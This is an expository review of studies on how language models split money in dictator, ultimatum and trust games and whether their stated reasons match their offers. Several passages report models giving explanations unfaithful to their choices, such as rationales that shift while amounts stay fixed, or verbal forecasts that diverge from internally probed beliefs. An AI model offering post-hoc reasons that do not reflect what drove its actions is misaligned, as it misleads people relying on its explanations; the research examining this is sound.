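When a model is explicitly asked to be fair, the rule it follows can depend on whether it has to devise an allocation or choose one from a menu. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), most models that had to devise fair allocations put economic efficiency ahead of fairness, and only GPT-4o used available money to reduce inequality. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to pick the fairest allocation from a menu, both consistently chose equitable ones, in which everyone values their own share equally.

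### Estimates of how much models dislike inequality

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) estimated the Fehr-Schmidt parameters of open-weight models. The game was equivalent to a dictator game because the model kept the whole pot if the other player rejected its offer. Most models offered close to half, and those asked for a rationale tended to cite fairness and the academic literature. Gemma 3 offered nothing and cited rational self-interest.

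Cook and colleagues report the parameters as logarithms and swap α and β. Converted back, β is between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models they could fit, and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. Their human estimates for comparison are between 0.4 and 0.5. They conclude that most of the models show stronger inequality aversion than people do.

The multiplier example gives grounds for doubt, because all of these games had a multiplier of 1, where a strong dislike of inequality and a habit of halving both lead to $50. The high estimates also imply strange behavior. A player with a β above 1 who is ahead would rather destroy a dollar of their own than keep it, because they value the reduction in inequality more than the dollar. The same player would give $80 when m is 0.25 and end up with $20. The high estimates more likely reflect a habit of halving, which the formula represents as a preference.

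The offers also depended on details that aren't part of any fairness rule. Cook and colleagues described the game either in the first person, with the model as a direct participant, or in the third person, with an instruction to play Player A. They estimated by regression that Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 16% of the pot in the first person and 44% in the third. The payoffs were the same in both versions, so a preference about payoffs can't explain the difference.

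### Changes of wording, amount and unit

Einwiller and colleagues looked for this kind of instability more systematically in a November 2025 study. They tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They wrote ten wordings of the game by hand because they doubted that a model would generate neutral ones. By default, they set the pot at $10 and used the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, to tell the model that it was a helpful assistant.

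They then varied one feature at a time, with eight settings for each. The amounts were small or large, and some had 10 or 20 decimal places. The units included several currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice. The system prompts included an empty one, three very short ones and four longer ones associated with DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. Each model answered freely and then converted its own answer into the amounts kept and given.

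DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an equal split throughout. Gemini and Grok were much more erratic, as was Mixtral to a lesser extent. Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency. It also became more generous as the amount grew, while people tend to become less generous. The short system prompts usually made little difference, but DeepSeek's prompt made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini.

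An equal share is half, regardless of the unit or amount. An appeal to equal shares is therefore a poor explanation of Gemini's gifts, whatever Gemini wrote about them. It fits DeepSeek's and Claude's gifts, but so does a habit of halving, and none of the variations in this study distinguishes between the two explanations.

When models departed from an equal split, they usually favoured the recipient. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the pot, and Qwen was the main model that tended to keep more. Equal shares, equal payoffs and the Fehr-Schmidt formula all rule out giving more than half in this game. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* found a similar "altruistic" mode in the ultimatum game, with very high shares for the other player. An explanation that mentions only equality does not account for such offers.

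### Generous words and generous amounts

Einwiller and colleagues also counted how often the free answers used expressions of confidence or doubt, such as "definitely" and "I think", and connectives that often introduce a justification, such as "because" and "therefore". DeepSeek used more connectives, and more varied ones, when it split the money equally than when it favoured one side. It also used a wider range of expressions of confidence than the other models. Most of the models, including GPT-4.1 mini, offered little justification.

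Einwiller and colleagues take DeepSeek's language as a sign of deeper reasoning, but a count of connectives can't establish that. A model could write "because" repeatedly in an explanation that had no effect on how much it gave. The counts also don't measure how generous the wording was, so the study can't show whether models that sounded more generous gave more.

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, come closer to comparing models' stated strategies with the amounts they offer. They had six models play 2,700 ultimatum games over $10, with up to five rounds of bargaining. The prompt told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless. The proposer made an offer and labelled its strategy, choosing from a list that ran from "very greedily" to "very generously".

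The labels almost always matched the instructions, but the splits of greedy and selfless players were less extreme than Yadav and colleagues had expected. Based on human experiments, they had expected a greedy proposer to keep at least 70% and a selfless one to keep at most 30%. They suspect that training on human preferences makes models reluctant to go to extremes. The size of this gap depends on the cut-offs, and a model that keeps 40% could reasonably call its offer generous, but the labels still matched the instructions more closely than the splits did.

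### Returning a kindness in the trust game

A receiver in the trust game can appeal to reciprocity, because the sender has taken a risk that benefited the receiver. A receiver who gives this reason should return more when the sender has sent more. Returning the same amount to every sender would not be reciprocity, even if it were large.

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which both players start with 12 points. The sender passes on 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the researchers triple the transfer. After a transfer of s, the receiver has 12 + 3s points and can return any number of them. The payoffs are equal if the receiver returns 2s. The table shows the points returned under three policies.

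| Policy | Sender passes on 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay the transfer | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Equalize the payoffs | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Return a quarter of all points | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

Returns rise in every row, so a rise alone is weak evidence of reciprocity. A receiver who always returns a quarter gives 3 points even to a sender who sent nothing. A receiver who equalizes the payoffs may care only about the final amounts, not the sender's kindness. A researcher could separate a preference for equal payoffs from reciprocity by letting a die set the transfer. A receiver who wants equal payoffs would return as much as before, while one who repays kindness would have less reason to return anything.

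Ou and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard through their public websites between November 2023 and January 2024, and compared them with 82 women from an earlier experiment. In a single round, people and models both sent about half of their points. The models then returned 23 to 32% of the points they held, while people returned 17%. At these rates, after a transfer of 8 points, a model would return about 8 to 12 points and a person about 6. The models would more than repay the transfer, but equalizing the payoffs would take 16 points.

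This generosity did not carry over to a six-round game with the same partner. People doubled their first-round returns to 34%, and ChatGPT-4 went up to 51%, but Bard and Claude returned only 17 to 21%.

The games with several rounds also show how receivers responded to larger transfers. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share returned when the share sent rose by 10 points. The right-hand column covers games in which a die roll after each round could end the game early.

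| Receiver | Six rounds | Up to six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.2 | no data |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Claude | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bard | 0.3 | −1.5 |

ChatGPT-4's score of 0.2 was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and Bard's response changed direction between two nearly identical games. Ou and colleagues conclude that the models' adjustments look random and are not a stable trait. That seems right for Bard but slightly too strong for Claude, whose response was positive both times. A receiver who simply repaid every transfer would score about 1.3 between transfers of 4 and 12, not far above Claude's 1.0. A receiver who returned a constant share would score zero, even though they would return more points after a larger transfer.

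Ou and colleagues use "interactive reasoning" to mean adapting to the partner and the game. The instability they found is in the models' behaviour, because they did not compare the returns with written explanations. It still limits how well anyone could predict the returns from an explanation. If Bard had written "I return more to those who trust me more", an observer relying on that sentence would have predicted its returns poorly in the game that could end early.

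A single word in the prompt had a much larger effect. In one round, models that Ou and colleagues told to be selfish returned between 0 and 17%, and models told to be unselfish returned 37 to 50%. Among human players, those who had given least in a dictator game returned 18% and those who had given most returned 20%, so generosity in that game barely predicted how they would repay a stranger's trust. The models appear to have treated generosity and repaying trust as parts of one "unselfish" character. Even so, ChatGPT-4, when told to be unselfish, responded to larger transfers almost as strongly as people did in the game that could end early (2.8), but hardly at all in the ordinary repeated game (0.3).

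The set-up may have weakened any reciprocity. Each request covered five repeated games, and the same chatbot made both the transfer and the return, so there was no separate sender whose kindness it could repay.

### Could a vague appeal to fairness be accurate?

People who say that an offer "seemed fair" often haven't settled on a formula, but they may be truthfully reporting a general reluctance to take advantage of someone. A model's appeal to fairness could likewise describe a real but vague disposition that influenced the amount without fully determining it. The explanation would then be faithful even though it didn't specify a rule.

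The multiplier example shows the problem with this defence. Gifts of $20, $50 and $100 can all count as fair under some rule when m is 4, and so can gifts of $80, $50 and nothing when m is 0.25. If "fair" covers all of these, the explanation fits almost anything the model does, and an observer learns almost nothing from it. It would even fit a selfish model that gives nothing when m is 0.25.

A narrower disposition, such as a reluctance to end up with much more than the other player, is easier to test. A model with this disposition should give well over $50 when m is 0.25, because halving the pot would leave it with four times as much as the recipient. A model that halves the pot regardless of the multiplier, as a focal point would lead it to do, fails this test. Its explanation could still be accurate if "fair" meant equal shares of the pot. Adding a second recipient would help to check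 this. With a $90 pot, a model that divides the pot equally among the three players should give away $60, while a model with a habit of halving would give away $45.

Some evidence supports the defence. When Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game, for example as a currency exchange, the models shifted towards keeping more. A disposition to treat other people fairly might well have less effect when the prompt hides that another person is involved. But such a disposition would not explain why Mistral offered so much less in the first person, or why Gemini gave more when the currency was called "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin".

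In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) looked for dispositions that persist across games. They gave models 24 personas and measured their preferences with 15 standard tests, which covered concern for their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models then played three games in which private and shared interests conflict, such as deciding how much to contribute to a common fund. The test results did not consistently predict how the models played, but a statistical description fitted to a model's choices in one game helped predict its choices in the others.

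So something in how the models play is probably stable, and a vague appeal to fairness might refer to it. But the description that Abels and colleagues fitted also includes habits, such as repeating the previous action, which may account for some of its success. They also inferred preferences from choices and did not test whether a model that mentions fairness has the disposition it mentions.

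## Expected payoffs and appeals to how people play

A model that offers $40 "because it earns the most on average" gives a more exact reason than one that calls $40 fair. The claim can be checked against a forecast of how the responder will behave, and a different forecast would imply a different offer. Experiments with people are an obvious source for that forecast, so a model may cite findings and calculate payoffs in the same explanation.

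### What expected payoffs imply for an offer

Write p(x) for the chance that a responder accepts x dollars out of $100. A proposer who offers x earns, on average,

(100 − x) × p(x)

dollars. The table uses invented chances of acceptance.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.5 | $80 | $40 |
| $30 | 0.7 | $70 | $49 |
| $40 | 0.9 | $60 | $54 |
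| $50 | 1.0 | $50 | $50 |

Offering $40 gives the highest expected payoff, though only $4 more than offering $50. A model that believes these numbers and offers $50 "to maximise my expected payoff" has either miscalculated or chosen $50 for another reason.

The even split earns $50 for certain, while an offer of $40 earns $60 × p(40) on average. The even split is better only if the responder accepts $40 less than five times in six. An offer of $40 earns less than the even split if the chance of acceptance is 75% ($45 on average), but more if it is 90% ($54). In both cases, a proposer could say that a lower offer risks rejection, but a reader can't tell whether this supports offering $50 unless the proposer also says how large the risk is.

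Expected payoffs rarely justify offering more than half of $100. If the responder always accepts $50, the proposer gains nothing by offering more and loses each extra dollar. Even if some responders refuse $50 and none refuse $60, offering $60 earns the proposer more only if fewer than 80% of responders would accept $50.

The formula also implies that if people are less willing to refuse a given share of a larger pot, proposers should offer a smaller share as the pot grows.

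### What expected payoffs imply in the trust game

A sender who starts with $10, sends x and gets back a share r of the tripled amount ends up with

10 − x + 3rx = 10 + (3r − 1)x

dollars. Sending pays only if r is above one third. Because each dollar sent has the same effect, a sender who cares only about average earnings sends all $10 when r is above one third and nothing when it is below. With an expected return of 37.2%, the human average, sending everything leaves the sender with $11.16. With an expected return of 32% it leaves $9.60, and the best amount to send is zero.

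Average earnings therefore can't explain a transfer of $5, but caution can. Suppose three in four receivers return two thirds of what they get and the fourth keeps everything. Sending $10 leaves the sender with either $20 or nothing, which is $15 on average. A cautious sender who values each doubling of money equally (logarithmic utility) does best by sending $5. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models in the sender's role mostly sent nothing, the whole budget or a simple fraction of it, such as a half or a fifth. The fractions must come from caution, some other motive or a liking for round numbers.

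Each dollar the receiver returns lowers its payoff by a dollar, so payoff alone cannot justify returning anything in a single-round game. "I return $6 so that you will trust me again" is a payoff argument only if there is another round.

### Three uses of a cited finding

A model can use a finding about human play in at least three ways:

- As a forecast: the finding shows what the other player will probably do.
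- As evidence of a norm: it shows what people consider proper, and the model means to comply.
- As a script: the model takes its task to be playing a typical participant, and copies what participants do.

A forecast has to be about the right player. A proposer who wants to avoid a rejection needs to know which offers responders refuse. The finding that "proposers usually offer 40 to 50 percent" is only indirectly relevant, since proposers may offer that much because they expect lower offers to fail.

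The uses come apart when the researcher changes the other player.

| Use | Offer to a program that accepts anything | Gift in a dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The smallest possible | No guidance, because the recipient does nothing |
| Norm | Unchanged, if the norm covers programs | Whatever people consider proper |
| Script | Whatever people offer to such programs | The human pattern, about 28% on average |

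In the dictator game, the recipient makes no choice, so there is no response to forecast. A model that cites the human average of about 28% and then gives half doesn't follow its own citation. Human gifts cluster at zero and one half, so a typical participant may well give half, but about 36% of dictators give nothing. A model that copied people would therefore keep everything in about 36 runs out of 100, rather than give half every time. If the model is following a norm of equal division, the human average is the wrong evidence to cite.

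Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (*Exploit or conform?*, 2026) showed that the same statistic can work either as a forecast or as a norm. They told three open-weight models (Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer 30B) what percentage of a community believed cooperating was good. The models then chose an action in Snowdrift, a one-round, two-player game. Each player gains $3 if at least one cooperates. Cooperating costs $1.50, which the players split if both cooperate. The prompt used neutral labels for the actions, and each model answered 1,000 times per condition.

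If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 1.5 + 0.75q on average and defecting earns 3q, so cooperating is better only while q is below two thirds. When the prompt contained only the payoffs and the percentage, all three models stopped cooperating at about that point. They used a statement about what people approve of as a forecast of what the other player would do, and defected when that forecast made defecting the better choice. However, the models departed from payoff maximisation again when the percentage reached 100.

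Klingborg and colleagues then added that the user cared about money, about being consistent with the community's beliefs and about matching words to actions. With this addition, cooperation generally rose with the percentage. Part of the increase is obedience to the new text's request for conformity. Still, an explanation that mentions only the community's view is incomplete, because the same percentage can raise or lower cooperation.

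They also used a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so forecasting what others will do doesn't help a player earn more, just as in the dictator game. The models cooperated consistently only when the prompt mentioned conformity and did not also ask them to express a belief in public. When the prompt did both, the models endorsed cooperation more often as the community's support for it grew, but they almost never cooperated.

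No published study seems to have counted how often models cite experiments when they explain a choice, or to have planted a false finding to see whether the choice follows it. *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig's study of the ultimatum game, comes closest to a count. It concludes from the models' rationales, without giving a figure, that a "parrot mode", in which models merely copy responses from the experimental literature, plays "little to no role".

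An easy test would be to state a finding about human play in the prompt and vary it. In one set of dictator games, the prompt could state that people give 10% on average, and in another set, 45%. A model that uses the average as a norm or a script should give more in the second set, but a model that splits the money in half out of habit should not. For the ultimatum game, the prompt could state that responders accept $20 nine times in ten. Offering $20 would then earn $72 on average, more than any offer in the table of invented chances, so a model that uses findings as forecasts should lower its offer to $20.

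Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that for well-known games, models retrieve the textbook solution from their training text instead of computing it. If so, their appeals to expected payoffs would be recited arguments. But the textbook solution to the ultimatum game is the smallest possible offer, and Teo reports that models split ultimatum and dictator pots more equally than people do. Training text also contains decades of experimental results and much writing about fairness, and a theory of retrieval has to account for which of these a given prompt brings up.

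### Ten models with and without the veto

If a model offers money to avoid a rejection, it should give less in a dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, than in an ultimatum game, where they can. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, compared ten models' offers in the two games. They took their instructions from a 2011 ultimatum experiment by Andersen and colleagues in northeast India, where the pot ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. They added a pot of 200,000 rupees and adapted the wording for the dictator game. They also told each model that it owned either nothing or 493 rupees before the game. Each model answered every combination of these conditions 150 times, giving only a number.

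The table gives the share of the pot that each model gave away, as a simple average over the five pots.

| Model | Ultimatum game | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 15% |
| Opus 4.1 | 19% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 22% | 49% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 7% |

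Two of the names are doubtful, since the identifiers that the researchers list for "Opus 4.1" and "GPT-5.1" belong to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

Only the top five models gave more when the other player had a veto, as a proposer worried about rejection should. GPT-4 gave more than twice as much when the other player had no say as when they had a veto. If it had said it made its ultimatum offers to avoid rejection, an observer would have wrongly predicted that it would give less without the veto.

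Polachek and colleagues conclude that half the models failed to grasp the strategic side of the ultimatum game. The prompts may also have contributed. Those for both the ultimatum and dictator games advise that the smallest offer earns the most, but the ultimatum prompt adds that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount. A model that expected responders to do this would make very low offers, as Kimi K1.5 did. That expectation doesn't explain why Kimi gave away a third of the pot in the dictator game, where it could have kept everything without risk.

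The amounts given also varied widely between pots, which the averages don't show. Sonnet 4.5 gave 50% of a 200-rupee pot in the dictator game and 40% in the ultimatum game. With a 2,000-rupee pot, it gave 20% in the dictator game and 40% in the ultimatum game. This is the only stake at which its offers look like an attempt to avoid rejection.

People offered a smaller share of larger pots, from 24% of a 20-rupee pot to 12% of a 20,000-rupee pot. This is consistent with maximizing expected payoffs if people are less willing to turn down large sums. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose share fell with every increase in the pot, from 6% to zero. GPT-5.1's share fell from 50% to 42%, then rose to 48%. Kimi offered 19% of the 2,000-rupee pot and at most 5% of any other. Neither a steady norm nor a steady forecast of what people will accept explains such a pattern.

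Prior wealth made no significant difference to the human offers. The models offered less when they had prior wealth, except for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which offered about one percentage point more. The estimated drop was about 15 points for GPT-4 and Kimi and 9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The formula for expected payoffs does not include wealth. Wealth could matter to a cautious proposer, because someone with savings has less to fear from a rejection, but 493 rupees is trivial next to a pot of 200,000. A proposer who wanted both players to end up equally rich would have had reason to offer more.

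The researchers also tested whether the models were imitating findings about how people play. All the prompts began by asking the model to respond as if it were human, and one version of the ultimatum prompt repeated the request near the end. The repetition added no information about the game or the responder, but it raised offers by an estimated 30 points for Kimi, 21 for Opus 4.1, 15 for GPT-4 and 8 for DeepSeek-R1. Opus then offered about 40%, close to the average in the wider literature and twice the 19% that people offered under these instructions. Sonnet's offers fell by about 7 points, and it offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 of its replies, so if the models were imitating people, they were not all imitating the same behavior.

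DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Polachek and colleagues reproduce two examples, both for a pot of 20 rupees. In one, the model wrote that proposers tend to offer 30 to 40% and that people often reject offers below 20%, then settled on 5 rupees. In the other, it gave the usual offer as 30 to 50%, then 40 to 50%, then 30 to 40%. It switched between 1, 5, 8 and 10 rupees, partly because it did not resolve whether the user wanted the theoretical answer or a human one, and again ended at 5.

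An offer of 5 rupees is a quarter of the pot, which is below every average the model cited, so the model did not follow those averages as a norm or a script. The offer is one rupee above the 20% level below which, the model remarked, people often reject offers. The finding about responders therefore probably mattered more than the findings about proposers. But neither text gives the probability that any offer would be accepted, and the model could not have worked out that 5 was better than 4 or 6 without it. The two examples are also unusual, because DeepSeek-R1 most often offered 1 rupee and its average offer for this pot was about 6%.

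### Offers to people and to other models

Araujo and Uhlig collected rationales along with the offers. They tested GPT-5 mini, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 7B, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters. The pot ranged from $10 to $10,000. Some prompts asked the model to play for itself and others asked it to advise a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times. The models had to give the rationale before the amounts, so the rationale could have influenced the offer.

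GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% of the pot on average, Gemma 23%, DeepSeek 33%, the large Llama 44%, Mistral 62% and the small Llama 68%.

A proposer who uses findings about how people play to predict a responder's reaction has a reason to offer people more than AI systems, since people are known for rejecting low offers. DeepSeek's advice fits this reasoning, as it recommended that a person dividing $10 offer about 10% to an AI and 49% to a human. Gemma did the reverse, offering people 24 points less than it offered other AI systems. Prediction could explain this only if Gemma expected people to accept lower offers than AI systems would.

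The large Llama's offers are even harder to explain by payoffs. It offered an estimated 92% of the pot when it played for itself against another AI for $10, but recommended offering about 7% when it advised a person in the same position. The responder and the rules were the same in both cases, so the offer with the highest expected payoff was too. The 92% offer was also far more than the lowest share the model said it would accept from another AI in the $10 game, which was about 2%.

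Most of the rationales focused on the risk of rejection. Araujo and Uhlig found that models usually invoked fairness to get an offer accepted, and kept using the language of fairness when they moved away from equal splits. Many of these appeals to fairness are therefore better read as claims about payoffs. Models sometimes misdescribed the game, calling it zero-sum or recommending tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, even though there was only one round.

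Mistral gave the clearest case of a payoff argument that doesn't support its conclusion. It advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI responder, in order "to maximize the likelihood of having a non-zero distribution". Keeping $1 for certain has a higher expected payoff than proposing an even split only if the responder would accept the split less than 20% of the time, and Mistral gave no reason to expect that. Its argument covers only the chance of getting something, not the amount. The argument could still be the real reason for the offer, and an observer who took it literally would correctly expect more offers far above half.

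GPT-5 mini more often gave the textbook argument that a rational responder accepts any positive amount, so offering 1% is enough. This matches its low offers to other AI systems and its own choices as a responder, where the lowest share it would accept averaged 0.2%. It offered people somewhat more, though usually less than a responder who cares about fairness would accept.

Araujo and Uhlig compared each proposer's earnings with the most it could have kept. They assumed that a person accepts offers of at least 25% and refuses lower ones. For an AI responder, they used the same model's stated minimum for accepting an offer. When the large Llama played for itself against another AI, it gave up 96% of the maximum payoff. GPT-5 mini gave up 8% against another AI and 60% against a person.

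These percentages combine losses from offering too much and losses from offering too little. With a pot of $10 and a threshold of 25%, a proposer can keep at most $7.50. A proposer who offers $9 keeps $1, which is 87% less than that maximum, and one who offers $1 is rejected and keeps nothing. The large Llama's loss came from offering too much, while much of GPT-5 mini's loss against people came from offers below the assumed threshold.

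The sharp threshold may also make even splits look worse than they are. Under this assumption, an even split earns a third less than the best offer, but with the invented chances of acceptance above, it earns only 7% less ($50 rather than $54). Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models clearly do not maximise expected payoff. This is convincing for offers of 60% or 90%, but for offers near half, it depends on how often people would refuse slightly less than half. A model that offers half to avoid rejection may simply have a more pessimistic forecast.

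### What senders expect to get back

The same question arises for a model that sends money in the trust game "because the receiver will return some of it". Xie and colleagues tested this reason in 2024, with models that are now outdated, by making a return impossible. GPT-4 sent $6.90 out of $10 when the receiver could return money and $6.30 when the receiver could not. The expectation of a return therefore accounts for at most 60 cents of the transfer, or 9%. People sent 40% less when a return was impossible, $3.60 instead of $6.00.

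GPT-4's written reasoning changed more than its transfers did. One persona wrote about putting faith in people when the receiver could send money back, and another wrote about fairness and human kindness when the receiver could not. Xie and colleagues interpret this as human-like anticipation of reciprocity. The amounts suggest that GPT-4 would have sent most of the money anyway and found a suitable reason in each game. Generosity could be a motive in both games, since the experimenter tripled the transfer even when nothing could be returned.

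Two other games in the same study had stated odds. In one, a sender who refuses to trust gets $10. A sender who trusts gets $15 with probability p and $8 otherwise, so trusting earns more on average when p is above 2/7, or about 29%. GPT-4 chose to trust more often as p rose. At p = 0.1, one persona called the risk potentially too great. This payoff argument fits the numbers, since trusting would earn $8.70 on average, less than the certain $10.

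In the other game, the sender's probability of winning was 46% whether the outcome depended on a person or on pure chance. Among GPT-4's personas, 72% were willing to rely on the person and 21% on chance, compared with 54% and 29% of human participants. Because the odds were the same, the sender's own payoff can't explain why more were willing to rely on a person than on chance.

Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, let senders learn from experience how much they would get back. Each sender played ten rounds with the same receiver, a program that always returned 0%, 50% or 100% of the tripled amount. The prompt stated how many rounds remained and how much the receiver had returned on average. The table shows how much models told to maximise profit earned, as a fraction of the most a sender who knew the program's rule could have earned.

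| Sender | Receiver returns 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| o1-mini | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| o3-mini | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

A sender who keeps $10 in each round ends with $100. The most a sender can earn is $100, $150 or $300, depending on the receiver, so never sending anything earns 1.00, 0.67 or 0.33 of the maximum, which are exactly o1-mini's scores.

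In an excerpt that Li and colleagues print, o1-mini called the game "one-shot", argued that a profit-maximising receiver would return nothing, and concluded that it should send nothing. The argument is valid for a single round but misdescribes this game. Even so, it predicts o1-mini's behaviour very well and may be the real reason for it. o1-mini also could not learn from play whether its forecast about the receiver was wrong, because a sender who sends nothing gets nothing back from any receiver.

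DeepSeek-R1 started from the same textbook argument, then considered sending a small amount in the first rounds to see what came back. A reader would expect from this small early transfers, then larger ones to a receiver who returned money, and the DeepSeek models played this way. This approach lost them a little against the receiver who returned nothing and earned them much more against the other two.

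Changing the objective could override the forecast. When instructed to be risk-seeking, o3-mini scored 0.00 against the receiver who returned nothing, which was possible only if it sent all $10 in every round. It also sent everything to the other receivers, and scored 1.00 against the two generous ones. When instructed to maximise profit, it sent almost nothing to any receiver. Evidence about each receiver was available under both instructions.

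More recent models differ in what they expect receivers to do. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, showed 20 models the outcomes of five rounds and asked each model what share the next receiver would return. They used its answer to simulate five new rounds, showed it those rounds and repeated the process 30 times. The influence of the starting examples fades as the process repeats, so the later answers reflect what the model expected before it saw any examples.

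GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the human distribution, which has a mean of 37.2%. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected less than that. The human mean is about four points above the break-even return of one third, so a small difference in expectations can determine whether sending everything or sending nothing has the higher expected payoff. Two explanations that both cite "what receivers usually return" can therefore lead to opposite choices.

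Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 play the receiver after seeing one earlier round. Its own expectations about receivers predicted its returns slightly better than the human distribution did, with correlations of 0.823 and 0.817. A receiver moves last and has no one else's move to predict, so these expectations could have influenced its returns only as a norm or a script. The evidence that they did is weak, because a prediction that assumed no prior expectation still had a correlation of 0.794.

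### From a forecast to a choice

A payoff explanation can fail if the model doesn't act on its forecast, even a sincere one. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, found this failure in models playing assigned personas. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B how much money different kinds of people would send in the trust game. Then they had each model play 50 personas as the sender and compared the predicted and actual rankings using Spearman's correlation.

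The median correlation across nine traits was 0.83 for Gemma, 0.50 for the larger Llama and zero for the smaller one. All three correctly predicted how openness would affect their transfers. For education, every model's transfers partly reversed the order it had predicted. If one of these models had explained a transfer by saying that people with this much education tend to trust others, it would have been citing an expectation that its own play contradicted.

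In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical probes on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B to read what each model expected its opponent to do. The probes were usually more accurate than the models' verbal reports. In about 95% of games, the payoff would have been higher if the model had chosen the best action for the expectation the probe found. Part of the problem was a preference for one of the letters that labelled the actions, which would not appear in an explanation based on payoffs.

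Stated forecasts can also be weakly connected to actions. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested models in card-game-like situations with hidden information. After each model moved, it was asked for its belief in a separate request that did not show the move. Where the actions depended on the situation at all, they matched the stated beliefs more often than chance, by 0.19 for Qwen and 0.17 for Mistral on a scale where 1 is a complete match. OLMo did slightly worse than chance.

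The results are much better when a model reasons in writing first. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B) on games altered so that the published solutions no longer worked. In one, each player picks a number from 50 to 70 and earns that amount, plus a bonus of 24 for being exactly 2 below the opponent or 8 for being 1 below. A player who expects the opponent to pick 70 should pick 68 and earn 92.

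When the prompt described how the opponent reasoned, the models consistently chose the best response to the belief they had written down. Their errors came from following the opponent's reasoning for the wrong number of steps, not from the final calculation. Sobotka and colleagues had asked for a single letter with no reasoning, which may explain much of the difference. But accuracy fell sharply when Zhang and Sarkar replaced the description with 30 of the opponent's past moves, so that the models had to work out the forecast themselves. A model playing proposer or sender has a similar task when it relies on experimental findings, because the findings describe what other people did and the model has to infer what this player will do.

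## How well stated reasons match and predict choices

To measure how often models' stated reasons don't match their choices, researchers sort thousands of explanations into categories and compare the categories with what the models did. Reading a few explanations by hand can turn up a mismatch, but it doesn't show how common mismatches are.

### Turning explanations into data

Researchers begin with a codebook, a list of possible reasons with a definition and often an example for each. A labeller, who may be a person or a language model, marks which reasons an explanation contains. Each explanation becomes a row of ones and zeros that software can compare with the choice it explains.

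Three studies of models in economic games set up this process differently. Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, labelled every sentence of the written reasoning. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, labelled each explanation as a whole, as did Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*

| Study | What receives a label | Labels allowed | Labeller |
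|---|---|---|---|
| Leng and Yuan | Each sentence | One | GPT-4o |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Each explanation | Any of 15 | GPT-4o |
| Kundu and colleagues | Each piece of written reasoning | Any of 17 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |

The labeling rules affect the results. If each sentence can have only one label, a sentence that calls an even split both fair and safe is counted under only one of those reasons. If a whole explanation can have many labels, a consideration that the model mentions but rejects ("I could keep everything, but...") may count as much as the one it relies on.

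A codebook entry can also be too broad. The example of altruism in Leng and Yuan's codebook is "By choosing B1, A will get more in their payoff." A selfish player comparing the two options could also write that sentence, because it is only a fact about the game.

The usual check on the labels is to have two labellers mark the same texts independently and correct their agreement for chance. Cohen's kappa does this with the formula

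κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

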